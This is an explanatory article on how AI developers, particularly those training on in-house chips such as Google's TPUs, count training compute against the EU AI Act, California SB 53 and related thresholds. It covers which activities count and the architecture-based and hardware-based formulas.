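# Counting training compute on in-house AI chips against legal thresholds

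## Compute thresholds and why in-house chips complicate them

A compute threshold is a legal cutoff based on the number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Developers of models above the cutoff have extra duties, such as notifying a regulator, assessing the model's risks or publishing a safety plan. The European Union and California both have a threshold in force, and the US federal government had one from October 2023 to January 2025. In each case, the developer is the first to calculate how many operations the training took. Google designs its own AI chips and trains its own models on them in its own data centers, so nearly every figure in its calculation comes from inside the company.

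### Operations and speeds

A FLOP, or floating-point operation, is one addition or multiplication of numbers in floating-point form, a computer's version of scientific notation with a limited number of digits. A large language model consists mostly of billions of such numbers, called parameters. During training, the computer feeds text through the model in small pieces called tokens. It multiplies values by the parameters and adds up the products to predict the next token, then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change to make the prediction slightly better. Both passes are almost entirely multiplication and addition. The total number of these operations is the model's training compute, which can pass 10^25 FLOP over trillions of tokens.

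A chip's speed is a different quantity, measured in operations per second and written FLOP/s. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a policy paper that defends such thresholds, give an example with Nvidia's A100, an older data-center chip rated at 312 trillion FLOP/s for 16-bit numbers. A week has 604,800 seconds, so one A100 running for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP. At that rate it would take some 53,000 of them a week to reach 10^25. (The example has every chip running at its full rated speed all week, which real chips don't manage.)

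Total operations and operations per second are easy to confuse. The law firm WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) defines training compute as a cumulative number of operations "per second", which would make the EU's threshold a measure of speed. The mistake matters because laws can use either quantity. The 2023 US executive order set one threshold for models, in operations, and a separate one for computing clusters, in operations per second.

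### Why lawmakers chose this number

Lawmakers care about risk, but nobody can measure a model's risk directly before it exists, so they use training compute as a proxy. More compute tends to lower a model's loss (its average prediction error), lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and more capable models can do more damage through misuse or failure. Heim and Koessler concede that each of these correlations is loose and call compute "a very crude proxy for risk". A compute threshold will probably cover some harmless large models and miss some harmful small ones. Better algorithms also keep lowering the compute needed for a given level of capability, so a fixed threshold corresponds to greater capability each year.

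Their case for using compute anyway is mostly practical. A developer planning a run on tens of thousands of chips has to estimate the number of operations to budget for it, so the figure is available before training starts. Capabilities can't be tested until the model is finished, and users can't be counted until it is released. Compute is also hard to game, because a developer who uses less of it with the same algorithms gets a weaker model.

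Training compute also tracks cost, so a compute threshold keeps small firms and university groups out of scope. Heim and Koessler estimate that a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 costs $70 million, excluding staff and earlier experiments. They assume that an Nvidia H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, a price they call optimistic. The estimate also looks low because it implies high chip utilization. At that price, $7 million buys 3.9 million chip-hours, so each chip would have to sustain about 7 × 10^14 FLOP/s. That is around 70% of its rated 16-bit speed, while large runs more often reach about 40%.

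All this supports using training compute only as a first filter, as Heim and Koessler propose. The filter would pick out models that deserve a closer look, and evaluations would then determine what safeguards those models need. Heim and Koessler compare this approach with the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires extra risk assessments from online platforms with 45 million or more monthly users in the Union.

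They also acknowledge that no standard method of measuring training compute existed when they wrote, but they weren't very concerned. The compute used to train the largest models was growing about fourfold a year, so an error of a factor of two amounts to roughly six months of growth. That seems acceptable for a regulator who wants to know roughly which companies are at the frontier. The error matters more to a company whose model is near the threshold, because it decides whether the extra duties apply.

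### The thresholds and their present status

| Rule | Line | Dates | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Signed October 2023, revoked January 2025 | No legal effect |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 10^23 FLOP, as an indication only | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | In force |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | 10^25 FLOP | Duties since 2 August 2025, fines since 2 August 2026 | In force |
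| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | Signed 29 September 2025, in force since 1 January 2026 | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Signed December 2025 | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |

President Biden issued the executive order, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. The order matters now mainly because the 10^26 figure came from it.

The EU presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, unless its provider shows otherwise, according to the copy of the statute's *Article 51* on artificialintelligenceact.eu. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP, from guidelines the Commission published in July 2025, helps determine whether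 a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says this corresponds to a model of about a billion parameters trained on a large dataset. Under the same guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider itself if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. The guidelines don't bind the courts, but the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

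Models already on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Newer models had a year of duties without fines, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service keeps up to date.

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first state law aimed specifically at the most advanced models. Its threshold of 10^26 operations counts both integer and floating-point operations and, like the EU's total, includes later fine-tuning as well as the first training run. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows SB 53 in using the same figure. Illinois legislators considered their own frontier model bills in 2026.

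The EU threshold has faced the most pressure to change. Article 51 tells the Commission to amend it when necessary to reflect the state of the art, which it can do by delegated act, a rule made under powers the statute already gives it. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold*, reported that by mid-2025 France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to reduce the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported a revision. In April 2026 the Commission still hadn't committed to one, according to Bertuzzi (2026) in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*. Bertuzzi expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months.

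Lawmakers amended the AI Act in summer 2026 but did not change the compute threshold. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amends Article 50 and then Article 56, skipping Article 51, which sets the threshold. Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force* (2026), a law firm's summary, confirms that the duties on general-purpose models are unchanged. No delegated act seems to have changed the threshold since, so it appears to remain at 10^25 floating-point operations as of December 2026.

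The threshold could reasonably be raised or lowered. More efficient algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they need less compute to reach the same capability. Cheaper chips are a reason to raise it, because they bring smaller companies into scope. Evidence that models just above the threshold pose little danger would be another reason to raise it. The European Commission has also mentioned adding thresholds alongside the existing one.

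California's statute requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, the department must consider, among other things, whether parties other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Changing the compute threshold would still require a vote of the Legislature.

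### What crossing a line requires

In the EU, every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source models can be exempt from the first two duties. If training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, the provider must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that the model will meet it. It must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing; assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents; and secure both the model and the hardware it runs on. The open-source exemptions no longer apply. The provider can argue in its notification that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties end when it tells the provider so. If it disagrees,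 they apply from the moment the model met the threshold.

Fines go up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, for The Next Web, that the enforcement powers that began on 2 August 2026 apply to any company offering a general-purpose model in the EU, wherever its headquarters, and that refusing a request for information is itself an offense. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of models with systemic risk got additional questions about their extra duties.

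SB 53 requires less, and its requirements depend partly on revenue. Any developer above 10^26 operations must publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, and must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If an incident threatens imminent death or serious injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours. A developer whose revenue, together with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, follow it, and review it yearly. It must also include summaries of its risk assessments in the transparency report and regularly send the state summaries of the risks from using its models internally. The law covers anyone who has begun training with the intention of using that much compute, so a developer can fall under it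 well before the count is complete. The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to *California's SB 53*, an explainer from the Future of Privacy Forum.

While it was in force, Executive Order 14110 mainly required reporting. Companies had to tell the federal government about training runs above the compute threshold, including planned ones, how they protected the model's parameters from theft, and the results of their red-team tests (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave).

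### Chips that the developer designs itself

An AI accelerator is a chip built to do a neural network's multiplications and additions quickly, which makes it less capable at most other computing tasks. Nvidia's graphics processors are the best-known kind. An in-house accelerator is one designed by or for the company that trains on it. The main example is Google's Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), which Google has run in its data centers since 2015 and uses to train its Gemini models. Amazon has its own line of training chips, called Trainium.

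Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trains on Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium chips and Nvidia's chips. The TPUs are not in-house chips for Anthropic, since it rents them. But Google, which rents them out, also designed them and published their rated speed.

When a developer rents Nvidia chips from a cloud company, the information needed to estimate its training compute is spread across three companies. Nvidia publishes the chip's rated speed and sells the same chip to thousands of customers, many of whom measure its speed themselves. The cloud company knows how many chips the developer had and for how long, because it bills for them. The developer knows what the chips were doing. An official who doubted the developer's figure could check it against the cloud company's invoice and Nvidia's data sheet.

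For a Gemini model, Google is the chip designer, the cloud company and the developer, so there need not be an invoice for the compute. Heim and Koessler argue for compute thresholds partly because a provider can confirm how much compute an ordinary cloud customer used without seeing the model or its data. That argument is weaker here, because a company that is its own provider can only confirm its own figure. This does not suggest that Google miscounts. It probably has better records of its chips than any cloud customer has, but only Google holds them. The EU and California thresholds make no allowance for this, since both apply to total compute regardless of the chip used.

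A developer can work out its training compute from the size of the model and the amount of data, or from the hardware. The hardware-based count has four inputs:

training compute = number of chips × time × peak throughput × utilization

Time is the number of seconds the chips ran. Peak throughput is the chip's theoretical maximum speed, which depends on the number format, meaning the type of number and how many bits represent it. Utilization is the share of that peak the chips achieved. The A100 example left utilization out, which is equivalent to setting it to 100%. At 40%, reaching 10^25 FLOP in a week takes about 132,000 chips instead of 53,000. The formula multiplies its inputs, so errors compound. Overstating two inputs by 20% each overstates the total by 44%.

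## Which operations each law counts

Before using the hardware formula, a developer has to decide which chips and hours to include, because making a language model now takes much more than one training run. The developer pre-trains the model on trillions of tokens and then improves it in post-training. Post-training includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of chosen examples, and reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behavior more likely. Other models may write some of the training data, and researchers run many experiments whose results never go into the finished model. All of this uses chips, but the EU and California differ on which of these operations count.

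### The EU's cumulative total

Article 51(2) applies the EU threshold to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training, but it doesn't list the activities that make up the total. The law's preamble has a partial list. Under *Recital 111*, which the Commission's AI Act Service Desk reproduces, the total takes in activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment". The recital gives pre-training, fine-tuning and synthetic data generation as examples. (Synthetic data is training material that a model wrote, as opposed to a person.)

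Most of the detail is in an annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The Commission decided against an exhaustive list because training methods change too quickly. Its general rule is that providers should count all compute that "contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities", particularly compute that directly contributes to updating the parameters.

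This wide rule applies only to the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25. For other general-purpose models, the Commission defines training compute more narrowly, as the compute that directly contributes to parameter updates. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10^22 operations to train a model and another 5 × 10^22 to generate private data for it. The total is 1.3 × 10^23, but the narrow definition seems to count only the first figure, which is below the 10^23 threshold for general-purpose models.

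For the cumulative total, providers must count the compute for the forward passes that produced any synthetic data the public can't access. (A forward pass runs tokens through the model to get an output, without any learning.) This includes the compute for data they discarded. If a provider generates 100 samples and trains on the best 10, it must count the compute for all 100, because it needed all 100 to find the 10.

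Providers must also count the operations used to train any existing weights they build into the new model, whether by merging several models, averaging their weights or starting from an older model's weights. If a developer takes a model trained with 3 × 10^24 operations and trains it for another 8 × 10^24, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which is over the threshold even though neither training run exceeds it alone.

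The European Commission lets providers leave out the following:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible, because nobody may be able to tell it from other public data
- purely diagnostic work, such as evaluations and red-teaming
- exploratory research, and failed experiments in data generation, where the only benefit to the model comes through what people learned
- training the parent models used in distillation, a technique in which a "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a "teacher"
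- training auxiliary models, such as the reward models that score answers during reinforcement learning
- recomputation, meaning the repetition of intermediate calculations to save memory

Whether some operations count depends on whether their output is useful. The 90 rejected samples in the Commission's example count because the batch they came from was useful. If the developer finds the whole batch useless and discards it, none of it counts. The developer may have done the same work on the same chips in both cases, and it can't know which case applies until it has looked at the results.

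The exclusion for public data also gives developers a way to lower their totals. As the guidelines are worded, a company that publishes its synthetic dataset no longer has to count the compute used to make it. Most companies would probably rather keep good training data secret, so this may not happen often, but it could tempt a company whose model is just above the threshold.

The exclusions for teachers and reward models cover only the training of those models. The compute for running them isn't on the list. A reward model that scores millions of answers contributes to the main model's capabilities, and so do a teacher's outputs, so the compute for running both seems to count under the general rule.

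The way a company derives a small model from a large one can therefore affect the small model's count more than the large model's size does. Suppose a company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and wants a smaller version. If it cuts the large model down and continues training from the remaining weights, the small model's count includes the whole 9 × 10^25. If it instead trains a new model on the large model's outputs, the count includes only the new model's training and, probably, the large model's forward passes. That could easily come to less than 10^25, even though the two small models might be about equally capable.

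### California's definition

Section 22757.11 of California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. The total must include computing for "the original training run" and for "any subsequent fine-tuning ..." that the developer makes to an earlier foundation model.

The statute has no counting method for this definition. It doesn't mention synthetic data, reward models, distillation, discarded work or recomputation, and it has no equivalent of the Commission's annex.

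| Work | EU total for the 10^25 threshold | SB 53 total |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Counted | Counted |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counted | Counted |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Counted | Not mentioned |
| Generating public synthetic data | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Earlier training of weights built into the model | Counted | Counted for a preceding foundation model; merging not mentioned |
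| Training a teacher for distillation | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Training reward models | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Evaluations and red-teaming | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Exploratory research | Left out | Not mentioned |
| Recomputation | Left out | Not mentioned |

The natural reading of SB 53 leaves out most of the work it doesn't mention. Few people would say that an evaluation is part of the computing that trained a model. Synthetic data is harder to classify. A developer can argue that generating data is neither a training run nor a modification of a model, and that the Legislature could have named it, as the EU had already done in its recital. But "shall include" introduces what must be in the total without excluding anything else. The narrow reading, which leaves out synthetic data, seems somewhat more likely to be right because every item the Legislature named is a kind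 of training, but a developer that relied on it would be taking a risk.

The definition of a frontier developer also depends on who did the computing, since it applies only if "the person has used, or intends to use" that much computing power. A company that lightly fine-tunes someone else's model, originally trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, may have a frontier model, because the original training run counts toward the model's total. But the company hasn't itself used 10^26 operations, so it doesn't appear to be a frontier developer.

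The gaps are hard to fill by regulation. According to a California Assembly analysis of the bill, the amendments that answered opponents' concerns included one removing the Attorney General's power to issue regulations adjusting the law's scope. The remaining route is the California Department of Technology's yearly review, which can only produce recommendations. On its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* page, the department invited comments on the definitions until 1 June 2026. It must aim to recommend definitions that are simple to apply and that let developers know early whether the law covers them. Including synthetic data would make the total more complete but would work against both aims, because a developer may not know before training how many samples it will generate and reject.

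### The executive order and the unfinished federal rules

Like SB 53, Executive Order 14110 set a threshold of 10^26 "integer or floating-point operations". It set a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. Both applied only until the Commerce Department defined the technical conditions for reporting, as the order required it to do.

The department never finished that work. In September 2024 its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring quarterly reports on large training runs and computing clusters, but it had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the order. The bureau's AI diffusion rule of January 2025, an export control, also used a threshold of 10^26 operations, which it applied to the weights of some unpublished models. The department announced in May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, that it would rescind that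 rule.

Epoch AI, a research group that estimates the training compute of well-known models, wrote a 2025 newsletter post with policy staff from Google DeepMind. The post describes the order's method as adding up pre-training and post-training compute, without counting synthetic data. This is a sensible reading, but the order referred only to the computing power used to train a model and didn't name any stages.

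### One model, two totals

Suppose a developer spends 7 × 10^25 operations on pre-training a model, 2 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^25 on generating private synthetic data. Under the EU guidelines, all three count:

7 × 10^25 + 2 × 10^25 + 1.5 × 10^25 = 1.05 × 10^26

Under SB 53, the total is 9 × 10^25 operations if the developer leaves out the synthetic data. That is 10% below California's threshold, so the developer would have no obligations to the state for this model. If the synthetic data counts, the total is 5% above the threshold and the law applies.

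Counting the synthetic data doesn't affect whether a model of this size exceeds the EU threshold, because pre-training alone is seven times the threshold. It would matter for a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The EU total for that model would be 1.05 × 10^25 operations with the synthetic data, just over the threshold, and 9 × 10^24 without it, just under.

Whether discarded samples count matters about as much as whether synthetic data counts at all. If the developer in the example kept one sample in ten, and each sample took about the same compute, the kept samples account for only 1.5 × 10^24 of the 1.5 × 10^25 operations. Counting only those samples would give a total of 9.15 × 10^25, which is also below California's threshold. So even if a court decided that synthetic data counts under SB 53, the developer and the state could still disagree about whether the model exceeds the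 threshold.

### The dispute over synthetic data

The Commission included synthetic data against the advice of outside experts. Its in-house science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), assembled a pool of 15 experts between September 2024 and June 2025 to help with the rules for general-purpose models. The pool's study of compute, *Training Compute Thresholds: Key Considerations for the EU AI Act* (Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues, 2025), recommends counting computation that either directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs that depend on the model's current state. Heim had earlier made the case for compute thresholds in a paper with Koessler.

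Ordinary synthetic data fails both tests. Generating it doesn't change any parameters, and a developer can store it, sell it or use it to train a different model. Erben and colleagues liken it to a dataset written by people, and nobody suggests counting the effort that went into writing those.

Their example is Tülu 405B, an open model from the research institute AllenAI. In one stage of post-training, AllenAI collected many models' answers to a set of prompts, had another model rate them, and trained Tülu to prefer the better answers. The prompts, answers and ratings would all be useful for training other models, so the compute behind them doesn't count under the experts' test. The stage also needed the probabilities that an earlier version of Tülu assigned to each answer. Those are useless for any other model, so the compute used to produce them does count. The experts estimate that the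 countable part of this stage took about 5 × 10^20 operations, compared with 4 × 10^25 for training the original model.

Erben and colleagues also have practical objections. Auditors can't easily tell whether a dataset contains synthetic text, let alone which model wrote it. UltraFeedback, a public dataset of rated answers, came from 17 models, many of them closed models whose compute nobody outside knows. The compute used per training example also depends on how selective the developer is. Keeping the best of 100 answers takes ten times as much as keeping the best of 10. A rule that counted data made in-house but not data from outside suppliers would treat two companies differently for training on the same material.

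The Commission's rule settles some of these questions. It counts all rejected samples. It treats synthetic data that a developer buys the same as data it generates itself, as long as both are private, although a buyer may have trouble finding out how much compute the seller used. It excludes public synthetic data for much the same reason the experts gave, which is that it may be impossible to identify.

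The reuse problem is more serious, and the Commission's rule doesn't solve it. Suppose a company uses 1.5 × 10^25 operations to generate a private dataset, then trains five models on all of it. Under a literal reading of the guidelines, the full 1.5 × 10^25 counts toward each model's total. A small model that took only 10^24 operations to train would then exceed the EU threshold because of its data alone. The company could still argue in its notification that the model isn't among the most capable, and would probably succeed, but the count no longer closely tracks the model's size.

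The strongest argument for the Commission's position is that Recital 111 names synthetic data generation. Recitals aren't binding, but courts use them to interpret the law. The experts acknowledge this and say that the recital tempers their advice. Another argument is that a company could move much of its compute from training to data generation, and a total that excluded data generation would then miss a real source of the model's abilities.

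This dispute matters more when generating the data takes more compute. Epoch AI estimates that generating data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of its pre-training compute, and calls phi-4 a relatively extreme case. At shares like this, the dispute only affects models fairly close to a threshold. Erben and colleagues also proposed letting developers skip detailed tracking of minor activities that together make up less than 20% of the total, unless the regulator asked for it. Synthetic data is about 14% in the example above. The Commission didn't adopt that exemption, though it does allow a margin of error in the overall estimate.

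### What a sum of training stages misses

Epoch AI and its Google DeepMind co-authors argue more broadly that a sum of pre-training and post-training compute leaves out much of the compute that goes into distillation, synthetic data and reward models. They say that when the EU drafted the AI Act, pre-training took 90–99% of a model's training compute, so it hardly mattered what else a law counted, but developers have since come to rely on these other techniques.

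Distillation, the clearest case, uses compute in three places: training the teacher, running the teacher to produce outputs, and training the student. Regulators have typically counted only the student's training. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's performance while using 3% of the teacher's training compute. Meta used a much larger model, Behemoth, to help train the smaller Llama 4 models. Reward models can also take a lot of compute, since a laboratory may generate millions of answers to build one. OpenAI researchers partly credited their reward models for a gold-medal result at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad.

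The EU's total counts more of this compute than the paper's description of the usual approach suggests. It includes the compute used to generate private synthetic data and probably the compute used to run teachers and reward models. But the Commission chose to leave out the compute used to train teachers and reward models, and training accounts for by far the largest part of a teacher's compute.

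There are good reasons not to count the teacher's training compute. If it counted in full, every model distilled from a frontier model would have a frontier-sized total, even one small enough to run on a phone. A threshold meant for a few very capable models would then cover dozens of weak ones. Counting only a share of the teacher's compute would be fairer, but Erben and colleagues point out that nobody knows how to calculate the share. Even if researchers could measure how much a helper model improved the main one, they couldn't reliably convert that improvement into a number of operations. The AI Act also lets the Commission designate an unusually capable student model whatever its compute.

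SB 53 grants no such power of designation, so the objection is more serious in California. A developer could train a very large teacher, never release it, and sell students that each took well under 10^26 operations to train. The teacher would still make the company a frontier developer, but the students might not be frontier models, and the duty to publish a transparency report applies to frontier models.

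Another part of the complaint is that a plain sum treats every operation alike, though some kinds of training improve a model much more per operation than others. Epoch AI compares OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1-high, which had further training in reasoning and spent more time on each answer. On GPQA Diamond, a test of hard science questions, o1-high scored 77% and GPT-4o scored 48%. The extra training probably took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. (Epoch AI isn't certain that o1 was built on GPT-4o, and some of the gain came from the longer answers.) Changing which operations count wouldn't fix this. A regulator would have to give different weights to different kinds of training, and researchers don't yet know what the weights should be.

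The paper argues that regulators can still use compute to identify which models deserve a closer look, which is roughly the role that Heim and Koessler proposed for it. Epoch AI's own published estimates also simply add pre-training and post-training compute, without synthetic data, so they are closer to the narrow reading of SB 53 than to the EU's total. Comparing them with the EU threshold would therefore tend to understate a model's compute.

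### Reinforcement learning on a shared fleet

Both laws count reinforcement learning, which now uses too much compute for a developer to treat as negligible. Erben and colleagues estimate that supervised fine-tuning of Meta's Llama 3 405B took about 1% as much compute as its pre-training. For DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from early 2025, they estimate that post-training took about 20% of the compute budget. Epoch AI found in 2025 that compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months, and expected it could soon make up most of the total.

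Much of this compute goes into generating attempts. As a rule of thumb, a forward pass takes about two operations per parameter for each token, and a full training pass takes about six. If a developer trains on every token the model generates, generation takes a quarter of the compute. If it trains on only one token in nine, generation takes 18 operations for every 6 used for learning, or three quarters of the compute. In the example above, that would be 1.5 × 10^25 of the 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. The imbalance can be far greater. AlphaGo Zero, the DeepMind system that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 operations to choose each move and 10^11 to learn from it, a ratio of more than 500 to 1.

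Generation in reinforcement learning counts even under the JRC experts' narrower test, because the attempts depend on the model's current state. But an attempt can differ only slightly from a piece of synthetic data. A developer might have its model answer a million questions, keep the best answers and train the model on them. If the developer calls this reinforcement learning, SB 53 plainly covers all of it. If the developer calls the first step data generation and the second fine-tuning, it can argue that the first step, which may use more compute, doesn't count. In the EU the name matters less, because private synthetic data counts anyway.

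Generating attempts is also the same kind of work as answering users, since in both cases the model reads a prompt and produces tokens. For pre-training, a developer usually sets aside a large block of closely connected chips for weeks or months, so it is fairly clear how many chips it used and for how long. But the developer can spread generation over many smaller groups of chips, including ones that serve customers at busier times of day.

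Renting a separate cluster for training keeps that work apart from a developer's other computing, but a company like Google can move its own chips back and forth between training and serving users. A hypothetical fleet of a million chips, each sustaining 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, could do the example's entire 2 × 10^25 operations of reinforcement learning in about 14 hours. Spread over three months, those operations would be about 0.6% of the fleet's work, so they would barely change its total.

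The chips' own activity records can't separate the operations a law counts from the ones it leaves out. They capture all the computation, whatever the training method, which Erben and colleagues consider an advantage of measuring hardware use. The usual measure of chip utilization doesn't even distinguish training from inference when both run on one chip at the same time, although Erben and colleagues think this is probably rare in frontier training.

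Whether a forward pass counts therefore depends on the purpose of the job. The same model on the same chip might spend one hour answering customers, the next on an evaluation and the next generating attempts for reinforcement learning, and only the last counts toward either total. Some work has more than one purpose. If a company later trains a model on private conversations with its users, the model's responses closely resemble private synthetic data, but the company generated them to serve the users and would have done so anyway. The Commission's guidelines don't address this case. A company with one shared fleet needs to label each job when it runs, or it will have to reconstruct the purpose months later from whatever records its scheduling software kept.

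## Two ways to count: from the model and from the hardware

Once a developer has decided which jobs count, it has to work out how many operations each one took. It can use the architecture-based count, which multiplies the operations per token by the number of tokens, or the hardware-based count. The European Commission's guidelines describe both and let providers use either, or any other method that is accurate enough.

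### Six operations per parameter per token

Nearly all of a language model's arithmetic is matrix multiplication, and the number of operations can be worked out from the number of parameters. A layer that turns 1,000 input numbers into 1,000 output numbers has a million parameters, one for each pairing of an input with an output. To get one output, the chip multiplies each input by the parameter for that pairing and adds up the products, which takes 1,000 multiplications and about as many additions. All 1,000 outputs therefore take about two million operations, or two per parameter. The ratio is the same for a layer of any size, so a forward pass through a model with P parameters takes about 2P operations per token.

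The backward pass takes about twice as many, because the chip has two things to calculate at each layer. It needs to know how much each parameter contributed to the error, in order to adjust that parameter. It also needs to know how much each input contributed, in order to carry on to the layer before. Each calculation is a matrix multiplication of the same size as the one in the forward pass, so each takes another 2P operations. The two passes together take 6P per token, and over D tokens the total is:

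C ≈ 6 × P × D

D is the number of tokens the model processes, including repeats. One of the European Commission's example models went through a dataset of 61 billion tokens 164 times, so its D is about 10 trillion.

The formula ignores many small operations, such as adding constants to a layer's outputs and rescaling values between layers. Developers broadly agree that these can be left out. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body that Google founded with Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* on measuring training compute accepts any set of approximations that together change the total by less than 5%.

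### Long contexts

The biggest omission from 6PD is part of attention, the step in which the model compares each token with earlier ones in its context. The compute needed for these comparisons depends on the context length, which 6PD doesn't include.

A short calculation shows when it matters. In a standard transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, a layer of width d represents each token with d numbers and has about 12d² parameters. The forward pass through that layer therefore takes about 24d² operations per token. Comparing the token with the others in a context of n tokens takes, on average, about 2nd more. Attention therefore increases the simple count by a fraction of about:

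2nd / 24d² = n / 12d

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has a width of 16,384. With a context of 8,000 tokens the fraction is about 4%, and with 131,000 tokens it is about 67%. Meta used the long context for only about 5% of training, so the average is about 7%. Erben and colleagues found a similar difference in their study for the JRC, where the simple formula gave 3.8 × 10^25 operations for this model and a detailed calculation gave 4.06 × 10^25. They consider the difference small and recommend the simple formula for most training phases, though the difference is slightly more than the Frontier Model Forum would allow.

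If a model of this width trained entirely on contexts of 131,000 tokens, the simple formula would miss about 40% of the operations, a much larger error. Long contexts could become more common as developers do more reinforcement learning on long chains of reasoning.

The European Commission's guidelines include a test for when a developer can ignore the compute that depends on context length, but the test appears to contain a mistake. It compares the number of parameters with a twelfth of the number of tokens in the context. A model with a billion parameters would pass even with a context of a hundred million tokens, so the test rules out almost nothing. The fraction n/12d, where n is the context length and d is the model's width, suggests that the test should use the width instead. The 2020 scaling laws paper that the guidelines cite for the formula uses the width. Llama 3.1 405B easily passes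 the corrected test at 8,000 tokens, where its width is about 25 times a twelfth of the context. At 131,000 tokens, the width is only 1.5 times a twelfth of the context, so a developer should do the detailed calculation.

### Parameters that do less work, or more

A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks called experts and sends each token through only a few of them. For such a model, P must be the number of active parameters, those the model uses for one token. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, of which 50 billion are active, and trains on 20 trillion tokens. The correct total is 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the EU threshold of 10^25. Using all trillion parameters would give 1.2 × 10^26, which is above both the EU and California thresholds. The guidelines define P as the total number of parameters, which works only because they restrict the formula to dense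 models, which use every parameter for every token.

Some developers build a mixture-of-experts model from models they have already trained, and the formula doesn't count that earlier training. Erben and colleagues give the example of a developer who combines ten models, each trained with 10^25 operations. They would count only the largest, 10^25, because combining models mostly uses abilities the models already have. They acknowledge that a developer could exploit this rule by combining one large model with many slightly smaller ones. The Commission's rule on combined weights seems to require adding all ten, for a total of 10^26.

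Developers also sometimes freeze part of a model, which means leaving those parameters unchanged while training the rest. They might do this to add image input to a finished language model. A frozen parameter takes 4 operations per token instead of 6, since the chip doesn't have to calculate how to adjust it but still has to carry the error back through it. If a developer adds 5 billion new parameters to 100 billion frozen ones, each token takes 430 billion operations:

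6 × 5 billion + 4 × 100 billion = 430 billion

The simple formula would give 630 billion. The true number is even lower if all the frozen parameters come before the new ones, because the backward pass can then stop before reaching them, and each frozen parameter takes only 2 operations per token.

Work without a backward pass also takes 2 operations per parameter per token. This includes generating synthetic data, making attempts in reinforcement learning, and running a teacher or reward model. P is then the size of whichever model does the work. The estimate for Tülu 405B in the previous section included both training and forward-only work. Training took 6 operations per parameter per token, and running the earlier version of the model took 2. Erben and colleagues therefore multiplied 8 by 405 billion parameters and 150 million tokens to get about 5 × 10^20 operations.

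A developer can apply these rules to each phase and add up the results. The previous section had an example of a model with 7 × 10^25 operations of pre-training, 2 × 10^25 of reinforcement learning and 1.5 × 10^25 of synthetic data generation. If the model had 500 billion active parameters and generated its own data, those totals would correspond to:

- 23 trillion tokens of pre-training, at 6 operations per parameter
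- 15 trillion tokens of attempts in reinforcement learning, at 2, and training on 1.7 trillion of them, at 6
- 15 trillion tokens of synthetic data, at 2

The formula doesn't work for models that use each parameter many times per input. A convolutional network, for instance, applies the same parameters to every part of an image, so the number of operations depends on the image's size. For these models, the developer has to count the operations layer by layer or estimate them from hardware use.

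### Counting from the hardware

In symbols, with N for the number of chips, L for the seconds they ran, H for peak throughput and U for utilization, the hardware-based count is:

C = N × L × H × U

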